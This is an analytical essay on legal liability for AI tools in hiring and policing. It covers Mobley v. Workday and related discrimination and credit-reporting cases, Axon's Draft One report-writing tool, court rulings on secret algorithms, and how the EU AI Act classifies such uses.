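On 6 March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday argued that Congress had failed to pass amendments that would have expressly covered applicants, and that an earlier ruling for applicants had depended on deference to the EEOC. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin found that the earlier ruling did not depend on deference. She added that courts may still follow an agency's view when they find it persuasive, as she did here.

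Two federal appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, have held that this part of the age law does not protect applicants. Bussing nevertheless calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" and the order minor in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday asked to appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit, but Lin refused in July because an appeal at that point would not bring the case materially closer to an end (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit could still side with the other two courts after a final judgment, which would end the age collective but not the claims based on race, sex or disability.

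The order of 22 June concerned California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Lin let the state claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also rejected the argument that Workday's liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. In 2024 she had dismissed a claim that Workday had *aided* discrimination by employers, partly because Mobley had not identified an employer that discriminated, which he does not need to do for the agency claim.

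Lin also allowed a cancer survivor with asthma to continue her disability claim. In March the complaint had not explained how the software could detect such conditions. The new version alleges that the software uses proxies such as medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Lin struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an ordinary employer for using the tools on its own applicants. The plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add this theory, so she did not decide whether it was sound.

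### Who holds the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the applicants have to compare groups, but they have struggled to get the data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on two data requests on 29 May 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, she held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and the tests were done for legal advice. She also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand.

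Meanwhile, some subpoenaed employers had told the applicants to ask Workday. Lin asked for a second look at whether storing the data on its servers meant that Workday possessed them. According to Strydom, the answer in July was no, because the data are in password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts stop it from freely accessing. However, Beeler ordered Workday to produce official workforce records about its own staff because Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers.

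The ruling on privilege could encourage vendors to test through their lawyers and keep poor results secret. The ruling may help them less where the law requires the tests. Beeler relied partly on the fact that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator or tested for business purposes. A provider under the EU's AI Act has to include its test reports in the technical documentation, so it could hardly argue that they existed only for legal advice.

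### The dispute over a class action

The applicants also want to bring their claims as class actions, which would include everyone in the defined groups who does not opt out. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that:

- two different companies built the disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to use them;
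- recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the question of agency job by job;
- there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people;
- the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in the case do not include it;
- applicants report the same results from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

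The last point would not reveal much even if true. Suppose employers without the feature interview 3% of both older and younger applicants, while those with it interview 2% of older applicants and 4% of younger ones. The feature has halved older applicants' chances relative to younger ones. Yet an older person who sends 50 applications to each kind of employer would expect one or two interviews from each, and rejections from the rest. Only a comparison across many applicants would reveal the difference, and that requires the missing data on age. The lack of evidence that the AI scored particular people is a more serious problem for the applicants, because being scored determines who belongs to the collective.

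Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The table shows what she and the magistrate judge have decided and which questions their rulings leave open.

| Subject | What the court has ruled | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor as agent | A vendor can be liable if employers delegate hiring functions to it | Whether Workday's customers did so, and whether an appeals court will agree |
| Vendor as employment agency | Mobley's allegations do not support this claim | – |
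| Bias | The allegations of disparate impact are plausible | Whether any tool put a protected group at a disadvantage |
| Intent | Mobley has not alleged enough | Whether new evidence could revive the claim |
| Age claims by applicants | The federal age law allows them | Whether the Ninth Circuit will agree |
| Group action | Older applicants could receive notice and join | Whether the collective survives, and whether there will be a class action |
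| California law | It can apply to tools run from California, and an agent is liable for its own conduct | Whether Workday broke it |

### iTutorGroup and the federal retreat

Before *Mobley*, the usual example of automated hiring discrimination was *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*. The EEOC alleged that an online tutoring business had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. The business denied wrongdoing but settled in 2023 for $365,000.

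The alleged program needed only a birth date and a fixed limit, much like Lin's spreadsheet. It did not need AI, although commentators often call this the first AI hiring settlement. The employer chose the rule, so the case gives no guidance on a vendor whose system produces its own assessment. A settlement also sets no precedent. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, even before the change of policy in 2025.

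That change came in an April 2025 executive order, in which President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Neither this order nor the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidance repealed any law, and applicants can still sue. But the EEOC can investigate employers and demand their records before anyone files a lawsuit. Applicants must usually persuade a judge that their claim is plausible before they can demand records, and the Workday case shows how long they may then wait for data.

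### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for promotion at Intuit, an accounting software company. According to the complaint, Intuit required a video interview on HireVue's platform and refused her request for human captioning. Intuit rejected her, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". The groups argue that automated speech recognition performs worse for Deaf speakers and speakers of non-white dialects.

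Both companies deny discrimination, and HireVue has said that Intuit did not use its AI assessment in this interview. This factual dispute could decide much of the case. HireVue looks more like Workday if its software evaluated the answers, and more like Lin's email provider if the software only transcribed or displayed speech. Either way, the employer has its own duty to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, and it can provide a captioner without knowing how the software works.

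### Kistler v. Eightfold and credit-reporting law

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, two applicants sued a company that sells software for ranking candidates by their likely success in a job. According to HR Dive, they allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent, using unverified information from third parties. This claim does not require them to prove that the software is biased. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or customers provide.

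The applicants rely on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. The federal Act covers reports for employment as well as for credit. If it applies to Eightfold's scores, an employer must:

- tell the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get written permission;
- give the applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it;
- tell her afterwards which company supplied the report.

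The company that produces the report must let the applicant see her file and must investigate if she disputes its accuracy, generally within 30 days. It may not supply the report for hiring unless the employer certifies that it follows the rules.

Chang suggests that the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations to recruiters, which makes the agency theory harder to use. The route also does not require applicants to compare outcomes for different groups, so they can do without much of the data that the Workday plaintiffs cannot get.

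The main legal question is whether Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency", a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. In *Zabriskie* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not become one by licensing software for evaluating borrowers, because the lenders were the ones using it. Eightfold can make the same argument if it only processes the CVs that employers send it. The argument is weaker if Eightfold adds its own information, much as SCHUFA did in the European case on credit scores.

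Even a complete victory would help applicants only to a limited extent. The woman who scored 71 on the ranking tool could discover that it had recorded her two-year career break as four years, and have the error corrected. But if the dates were right and the tool penalised career breaks, there might be no inaccuracy to correct. She would still have the score in writing, which could help with a discrimination claim.

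HR Dive described the case as ongoing in March 2026.

### European decisions about employers and suppliers

European courts and regulators have mostly dealt with platforms that manage delivery riders and drivers. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's system for booking shifts discriminated against riders, because it lowered their ranking for late cancellations even if they were on strike. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service there, €2.6 million, partly over the algorithms that managed its riders. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that human involvement was more than symbolic in some of its decisions to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud.

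These decisions establish that a company cannot blame its algorithm, and the Dutch one supports the view that a recruiter's formal approval is not enough. But the platforms ran their own systems or got them from the same corporate group. None of the three decisions divides responsibility between an employer and an independent supplier.

In 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and found that some had wrongly described themselves as processors when they were also controllers. One reason they counted as controllers was that they used applicants' data to develop their products. The audit led to recommendations, not a ruling on who must compensate an applicant, and it does not bind authorities in the EU.

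### Could liability reach the model provider?

Courts have not yet applied the agency theory to a company like the supplier of the ranking tool's language model. Lin's reasoning has two requirements, one of which favors applying the theory to such a company while the other weighs against it.

The model provider is open to the claim that it participates in the hiring decision. The software firm's prompt sets broad criteria, but the model determines how much each skill counts and whether a career break matters, and it contributes more to the score than the firm's own code does. A spreadsheet, by contrast, applies a rule that someone else has written. Lin also held that automation makes no difference, so the provider could not defeat the claim simply because a machine did the work.

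The claim is much weaker on delegation. The employer delegated screening to the software firm and may not know which model the firm uses. The model provider sells the same service for translating recipes and checking code, and it has not agreed to act for any employer. Chang similarly argues that a company that publishes an open model has no agency relationship with an employer that runs it independently.

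The case is less clear when a provider offers its model through an API, because the provider processes every CV on its own computers. Applicants might argue that the provider is a subagent, meaning someone an agent appoints to do part of its work for the principal. The software firm would then need the employer's authority to appoint a subagent, and the provider would have to agree to act on the employer's behalf. Standard API terms are poor evidence of either. Applicants would have a stronger case against a provider that customised its model for a hiring vendor or advertised it for screening applicants. A provider that sold its own CV-ranking product to employers would be in Workday's position.

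Lin's concern about a gap in liability also applies less strongly here. Applicants can already sue the employer, and perhaps the software firm, for disparate impact even if neither knew about the bias. The gap returns if the model provider knows that its model marks down a group and hides this from its customers. Only the provider would then have the intent to discriminate, and the agency theory might not cover the provider.

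None of the hiring cases above depends on the use of a general-purpose model. The Workday rulings concern purpose-built matching and ranking features, iTutorGroup allegedly used a fixed age limit, and the Intuit complaint focuses on speech recognition. The claims against Eightfold concern its own reports and scores, whatever model produces them. To discuss a general-purpose model, Chang has to use a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT gave a journalist false information. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. On Chang's reading, the user remained the decision-maker because he wrote the prompt and recognised within about 90 minutes that the answer was false. A recruiter with 400 scores cannot recognise a wrong one as easily.

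No judgment in these cases therefore addresses a biased score produced by one company's prompt and another company's model. None establishes who is liable when a provider changes the model behind an API, or when an employer violates the vendor's terms by using a general assistant for hiring. *Mobley* may settle whether a hiring vendor can be an agent, but the disputed features came from Workday and a company it now owns, so Lin has no outside model provider to consider.

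## Cases and disputes in policing and the courts

Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, uses a language model to write first drafts of police reports from body camera audio. It is one of the most disputed products in American policing and, unlike the software in the hiring cases, is known to run on a general-purpose model. So far, the dispute has mostly involved campaigners, prosecutors and legislators. Courts have dealt more with older police software, often because the supplier would not explain how it worked.

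### How Draft One writes a report

Axon released the tool in April 2024, according to Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024). It uses Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's paid service for accessing OpenAI's models. An undated Axon product page names the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In the AI Act's terms, OpenAI would be the model provider, Axon the downstream provider and the police force the deployer.

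Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how the software drafts a police report. The software transcribes the recording. The officer enters the type of incident, how serious the charge is and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length for the report. The model then suggests details that seem to be missing, the officer types or dictates them, and the model writes the draft. It uses the recording's speech but not its video, so it cannot describe a gesture that nobody mentioned aloud. An officer can also skip the recording and have the model write the whole report from dictated or typed notes.

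The police report matters because it is often the only official account of an incident, as the ACLU (2024) points out. Prosecutors may rely on it to decide what to charge, long before anyone watches the recording.

### The safeguards and their limits

Axon's user guide describes four safeguards:

- The model leaves marked gaps where the audio lacks necessary information, and the officer cannot submit the report until they are filled.
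- The software can insert obvious errors, which the officer must find and remove.
- It can require a minimum amount of editing.
- The officer must sign a statement that the report is accurate and that he or she is willing to testify to it.

The two safeguards that best test whether an officer has read the draft, planted errors and a minimum amount of editing, are optional. Some forces recommend an amount of editing but do not require it. Planted errors can catch an officer who has not read the draft at all, but they are deliberately obvious, so finding them is weak evidence that the officer would notice a plausible mistake, such as words attributed to the wrong person.

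In one version of the product, officers can copy up to half the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software prompts them to sign. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also found that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

Axon's main evidence of Draft One's quality is a blind study in which 24 evaluators compared reports written with and without the tool. According to Axon, the AI-assisted reports were equal to the others in comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity, and better in terminology and coherence. None of the five measures covered whether a report matched the recording, so a fluent report with a false sentence could have scored well. The City of Boulder, whose police use Draft One, tells residents that the tool's drafts can contain mistakes.

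Even the languages the tool supports are unclear from its documentation. The May 2026 user guide limits the tool to English and advises officers to translate aloud, while Axon's *Draft One*, a product card from 2025, advertises support for mixed English and Spanish. A police force that serves many Spanish speakers would need to test the tool's Spanish support itself.

### The missing first draft

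In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Axon's Draft One, based on public records and Axon's manuals. Its main finding was that Draft One did not keep the model's original text. The officer edited the draft and pasted it into the force's own system, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so nobody could later tell which words came from the model.

Suppose a suspect keeps saying "yeah" while an officer describes an assault, meaning only that he is listening, and the report states that he confirmed hitting the victim. His lawyer can use the recording to show that the sentence is wrong, but she cannot show whether the model invented the confession and the officer missed it, or the officer added it. An invention by the model would cast doubt on every report the force writes with the tool, while an addition by the officer would cast doubt on the officer's honesty.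 If the officer dictated the account without a recording, there may be nothing to check it against, because the system does not store the dictation either.

Axon deliberately chose not to store Draft One's original drafts. At an industry discussion, one of its product managers said that storing them would "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor need not save every version. EFF replied that the officer is the only author of those versions, whereas the officer and the model both write a Draft One report. EFF has the better argument. A lawyer can cross-examine the officer but not the model, so the model's draft is the best evidence of what it contributed.

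Axon told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that its safeguards make AI use visible at every stage, but a notice that an officer used AI does not identify which sentences the AI wrote. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list reports written with AI. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office, which puts a disclosure in each such report, found more than 3,000 from about four months.

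Axon has since changed the product. It now advertises reports showing how many drafts each officer has generated, and the 2026 user guide lists a retention report for original AI-generated drafts. EFF's findings are reliable for the tool as it was in mid-2025 but may not apply to the version a force can buy today.

### Prosecutors' objections and the state laws

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept any police narrative written with AI help, although it hopes to rely on such reports in future. In Santa Clara County, California, the district attorney suggested a disclosure in each report, but one local force started using Axon's Draft One before the company had finished the disclosure feature. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan,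 where the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

Axon compares Draft One to the phone lines officers have long used to dictate reports before signing them. The comparison is only partly fair, because an officer who dictates a report decides what to include, while Draft One makes the initial selection for the officer.

Utah was the first state to legislate on AI-written police reports. Its law requires a disclosure on each report and the officer's confirmation that they have checked it. California followed with Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. KVPR (2025) reported that the disclosure must appear on every page. *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines* (Vince, 2025) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026.

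California's law goes further by requiring the force to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, according to *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder. The force must also record who used the AI and which audio or video the AI drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which presumably stops a lawyer from treating a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer once claimed. The law also limits how vendors use and share police data. After the signing, EFF noted that forces using Draft One could not comply unless Axon changed the product or officers saved the drafts themselves.

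Neither law replaces a conformity assessment, because neither requires anyone to test the tool before police use it. California's law does create the records that a good test would need. A researcher with access to 1,000 drafts, the final reports and the recordings could count the model's errors and how many of them the officers corrected.

### Would Draft One be high-risk in the EU?

Draft One, Axon's tool for writing police reports, would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if a European force used it only as Axon describes. Annex III lists particular policing tasks, and writing reports is not one of them. The closest is evaluating the reliability of evidence. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as judging whether evidence is authentic, accurate or credible, and excludes transcription, translation and the structuring of information. Draft One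 produces a document that may become evidence, but it does not judge whether anyone is telling the truth.

The table applies the examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page to tasks that a force could give a language model.

| Task | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Transcribe an interview and mark changes in tone, without judging truthfulness | Outside the policing list, unless it amounts to emotion recognition |
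| Link burglaries with similar methods | Outside the list |
| Sort convictions and probation reports into a file for an officer | Exempt, because it is preparatory |
| Check whether a witness's statements are consistent | High-risk |
| Estimate whether a detained young person will reoffend | High-risk |
| Flag social media users as possible extremists | High-risk, because it profiles them |

A tool that summarises an incident is harder to classify than one that transcribes it, because a summary leaves things out. In its examples for courts, the European Commission accepts that a transcription system could be classified differently if AI goes on to summarise the transcript or select the key arguments. But that comment is about assisting judges, and the policing examples contain nothing similar. The Commission also reasons that a transcription tool does not become high-risk merely because its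 mistakes could end up in evidence and affect someone's rights.

Small additions could make a tool high-risk. If Draft One began to flag where a witness had contradicted her earlier account, it would be checking consistency, which is a high-risk task. If a police force set up a general assistant to do the same, and the vendor had excluded police use, the force could become the provider under Article 25(1)(c).

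As a result, a tool that writes the main account of an arrest may not need a conformity assessment, even though a tool that ranks applicants for a shop job does. The Commission cannot close this gap through guidelines, because the list is exhaustive and changing it requires a formal amendment. Governments do not appear to be asking for a longer list. Minutes from the Council of the European Union record that Ireland was preparing a letter with other member states asking the Commission to consider police concerns in the guidelines.

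### The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. It has applied since February 2025, so it is one of the few parts of the Act that already restrict police use of a language model. Because the ban covers use as well as sale, a police force that asks a general-purpose assistant for a banned prediction breaks the rule whatever the vendor intended, whereas the high-risk category depends on the system's intended purpose.

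Three requests to the same assistant could therefore have different legal results:

- **Banned.** An officer uploads the ages, addresses and friends of 200 young men and asks which of them is likely to commit a burglary.
- **High-risk.** Camera footage places one man at a burglary, and the officer asks for help assessing the risk that he will offend again.
- **Outside both rules.** The officer asks which streets are likely to see burglaries next weekend, using only the places and times of past ones.

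The ban does not apply where the system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. In its draft, the European Commission says this condition is met where there is already a reasonable suspicion about the person. It interprets this exception broadly in its example of a system that predicts reoffending from a prisoner's record, violence in prison or socio-economic data. There, the Commission treats the conviction, or the suspicion behind the detention, as the verifiable fact.

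A conviction is verifiable, but it proves only the earlier offence, not the one the system is predicting. If any conviction were enough for the exception to apply, the ban would mainly protect people without a criminal record. The Commission could reply that probation services have to assess this risk somehow, and that classifying the tools as high-risk at least subjects them to testing. That policy is sensible, but it fits the wording of the exception only loosely.

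### Judges who use chat assistants

According to the Commission's examples for courts, systems that draft judgments are high-risk, even for small claims, as are systems that analyse the facts of a case and suggest which precedents apply. Keyword searches and timelines of the evidence fall outside the high-risk entry for courts. Polishing the style of a finished judgment and checking a draft for factual questions the judge has missed are exempt if the entry covers them at all.

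A judge could use a chat assistant for all of these in one afternoon. As with HR staff, it is unsettled when such prompts would change the assistant's intended purpose.

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a UK tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' documents. He had checked the summaries and had not used Copilot for legal research, which was more care than many would have taken. In the EU, summarising arguments for a judge could well be a high-risk use.

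In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including quotations that did not exist. Neals told the Senate that October that an intern had used ChatGPT, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search assistant. Lawyers noticed these errors because anyone can look up a cited case. It would be much harder to notice if an AI assistant left a defendant's best argument out of a private summary.

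An appeal court can correct a decision without examining the AI tool that contributed to it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce case order that relied on nonexistent cases. The court suspected that AI had invented them, but it did not need to establish which product was used or who had tested it. Colombia's Constitutional Court went further in a 2024 ruling (T-323) about a judge who had consulted ChatGPT. It allowed judges to use such help but expected them to disclose it, verify the answers and do their own reasoning.

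### When the supplier keeps its software secret

Police forces and courts often buy tools whose suppliers refuse to explain how they work. Three older cases deal with that problem. None involves a language model, but their reasoning would apply to one that a force can access only through an API.

#### *Bridges* and the duty to check for bias

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled for him on three of his five grounds. One of the three was that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes.

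The supplier would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons, so neither Bridges's expert nor the police could determine whether the software was biased. The court found the secrecy understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, because a public body cannot delegate its duty to check for bias. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The police pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone was stopped, but the court did not consider that enough, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

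The court required the police to make a reasonable effort to find out whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased or order the supplier to disclose anything. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police without using the training data. It found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at the stricter match settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser settings. A force could test a rented language model from outside in much the same way.

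#### *Loomis* and the secret risk score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court required much less of a deployer in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The supplier treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not understand the score well enough to challenge it.

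The court allowed the score because Loomis could check the answers that went into it and because the score was not the deciding factor. But it required written warnings to judges that the method was secret, that the score described groups and not individuals, that some studies had raised concerns about minority offenders, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

Under *Loomis*, a court has to know that its tool has limits but does not have to resolve them. A warning about possible racial bias does not give a judge a way to adjust the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that her court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

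The case also involved repurposing, because the developers had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff with treatment and supervision, not to help judges choose a sentence. In the EU, a court that extended a probation tool to sentencing might be making a substantial modification if the original assessment had not covered that use. A tool that predicts reoffending for a criminal court would be high-risk either way.

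Canada's Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). It held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to keep accurate information about prisoners. The service had used psychological risk tests on Indigenous prisoners for years without checking whether the tests worked for them, despite knowing of concerns that they might not.

#### *Arteaga* and the right to see how a search worked

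After an armed robbery in New Jersey, local analysts searched for the robber's face and found no match. Investigators then sent the footage to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses later picked him out of a set of photographs. The trial judge refused his lawyers' request for details of the search, including the name of the software, its error rates, any edits to the image, the other candidates it returned and the analyst's qualifications.

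In June 2023 a state appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga*, even though another state's police had run the search. It reasoned that the defence needed this information to test whether the identification was reliable, particularly because the technology was new and the courts had not examined it. The court did not decide whether the technology worked, and its ruling binds only courts in New Jersey.

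Trade secrets need not prevent this kind of disclosure. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the same appeals court had given a defendant's experts access to the source code of DNA analysis software under an order that kept the code confidential.

The reasoning in *Arteaga* would support a request for the name and version of the model behind Draft One, the instructions Axon gives it and the original draft. But a right to disclosure does not help defendants if the police force never kept the draft, so California's retention rule is at least as important to them as its disclosure notice. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on such a request for an AI-written police report.

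### What differs when the deployer is the state

Criminal defendants start in a better position to get evidence than the people suing Workday, who have spent years trying to get data about how its tools treated applicants. EU law gives defendants access to the material evidence that the authorities hold, and US prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence. If the authorities or prosecutors do not comply, a judge can exclude evidence or stop the trial.

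The right mainly covers what the authorities have, which limits its use for general-purpose models. A police force that rents a tool will rarely hold the model provider's bias tests. If nobody in the supply chain gave them to the force, a defendant may obtain full disclosure of its file and still learn little about the model. *Bridges* suggests that the force should have asked for evidence or done its own tests before using the tool, which would partly address this problem.

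In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about software that screens airline passengers, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. One reason was that it might be impossible to explain why the program had flagged a passenger, who would then have no effective way to challenge the result. A language model with fixed parameters does not change its criteria in this way, but its outputs can be just as hard to explain.

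#### The non-public register

Defendants and researchers will also find it harder to learn that a police tool exists. Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to register them in a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

The secure section also contains less than the public one. Under the 2024 text, the provider of a police tool does not have to enter a description of the tool's data and operating logic, the declaration of conformity or the instructions for use. Police forces do not enter summaries of their fundamental rights impact assessments, though other public bodies must publish theirs. Even an authority with access to the secure section would have to request these documents separately.

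Some secrecy is justified, because a public description of how a system detects money laundering could help people avoid detection. Criminals seem less likely to benefit from knowing that a police force uses AI to check whether witness statements are consistent. A register with the name, provider and general purpose of each tool would let defence lawyers know what to ask about without revealing how the tools work.

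Systems for judges are registered in the public section, because the secrecy rule does not cover point 8 of Annex III. An entry for a tool that drafts civil judgments would therefore be public. But the draft guidelines treat criminal courts as law enforcement authorities as well as judicial ones. A tool that predicts reoffending for a criminal court falls under the policing list, so its entry would be secret.

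The requirement to notify people is also weaker in policing than in hiring. For police systems, the Act refers to the data protection rules for law enforcement, which let member states delay or restrict what people are told if telling them would harm an investigation.

### Why none of these cases tests a conformity assessment

The British, American and Canadian courts applied equality law, the right to a fair trial, disclosure rules and a statute about prison records. None of those cases involved a declaration of conformity, and the simplest reason is that the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

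A conformity assessment would have helped the police in *Bridges* because it would have included tests for bias, but it might not have been enough by itself. The court held that the force could not delegate its duty, so a supplier's signature would probably not protect a force that never looked at the test results. In *Loomis*, the technical documentation would have described the tool's general logic and its accuracy for different groups, but the AI Act does not give a defendant the right to read it. He could ask the court under Article 86 to explain the score's role.

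Even after 2027, a criminal court may seldom have to decide whether a conformity assessment was adequate. National rules on evidence, not the AI Act, determine whether evidence from a tool that nobody had properly assessed is admissible, and a judge who doubts the tool can give its output no weight. The first rulings on a police tool's conformity assessment may therefore come from a dispute between its provider and a market surveillance authority, which need not involve the people the tool was used on.
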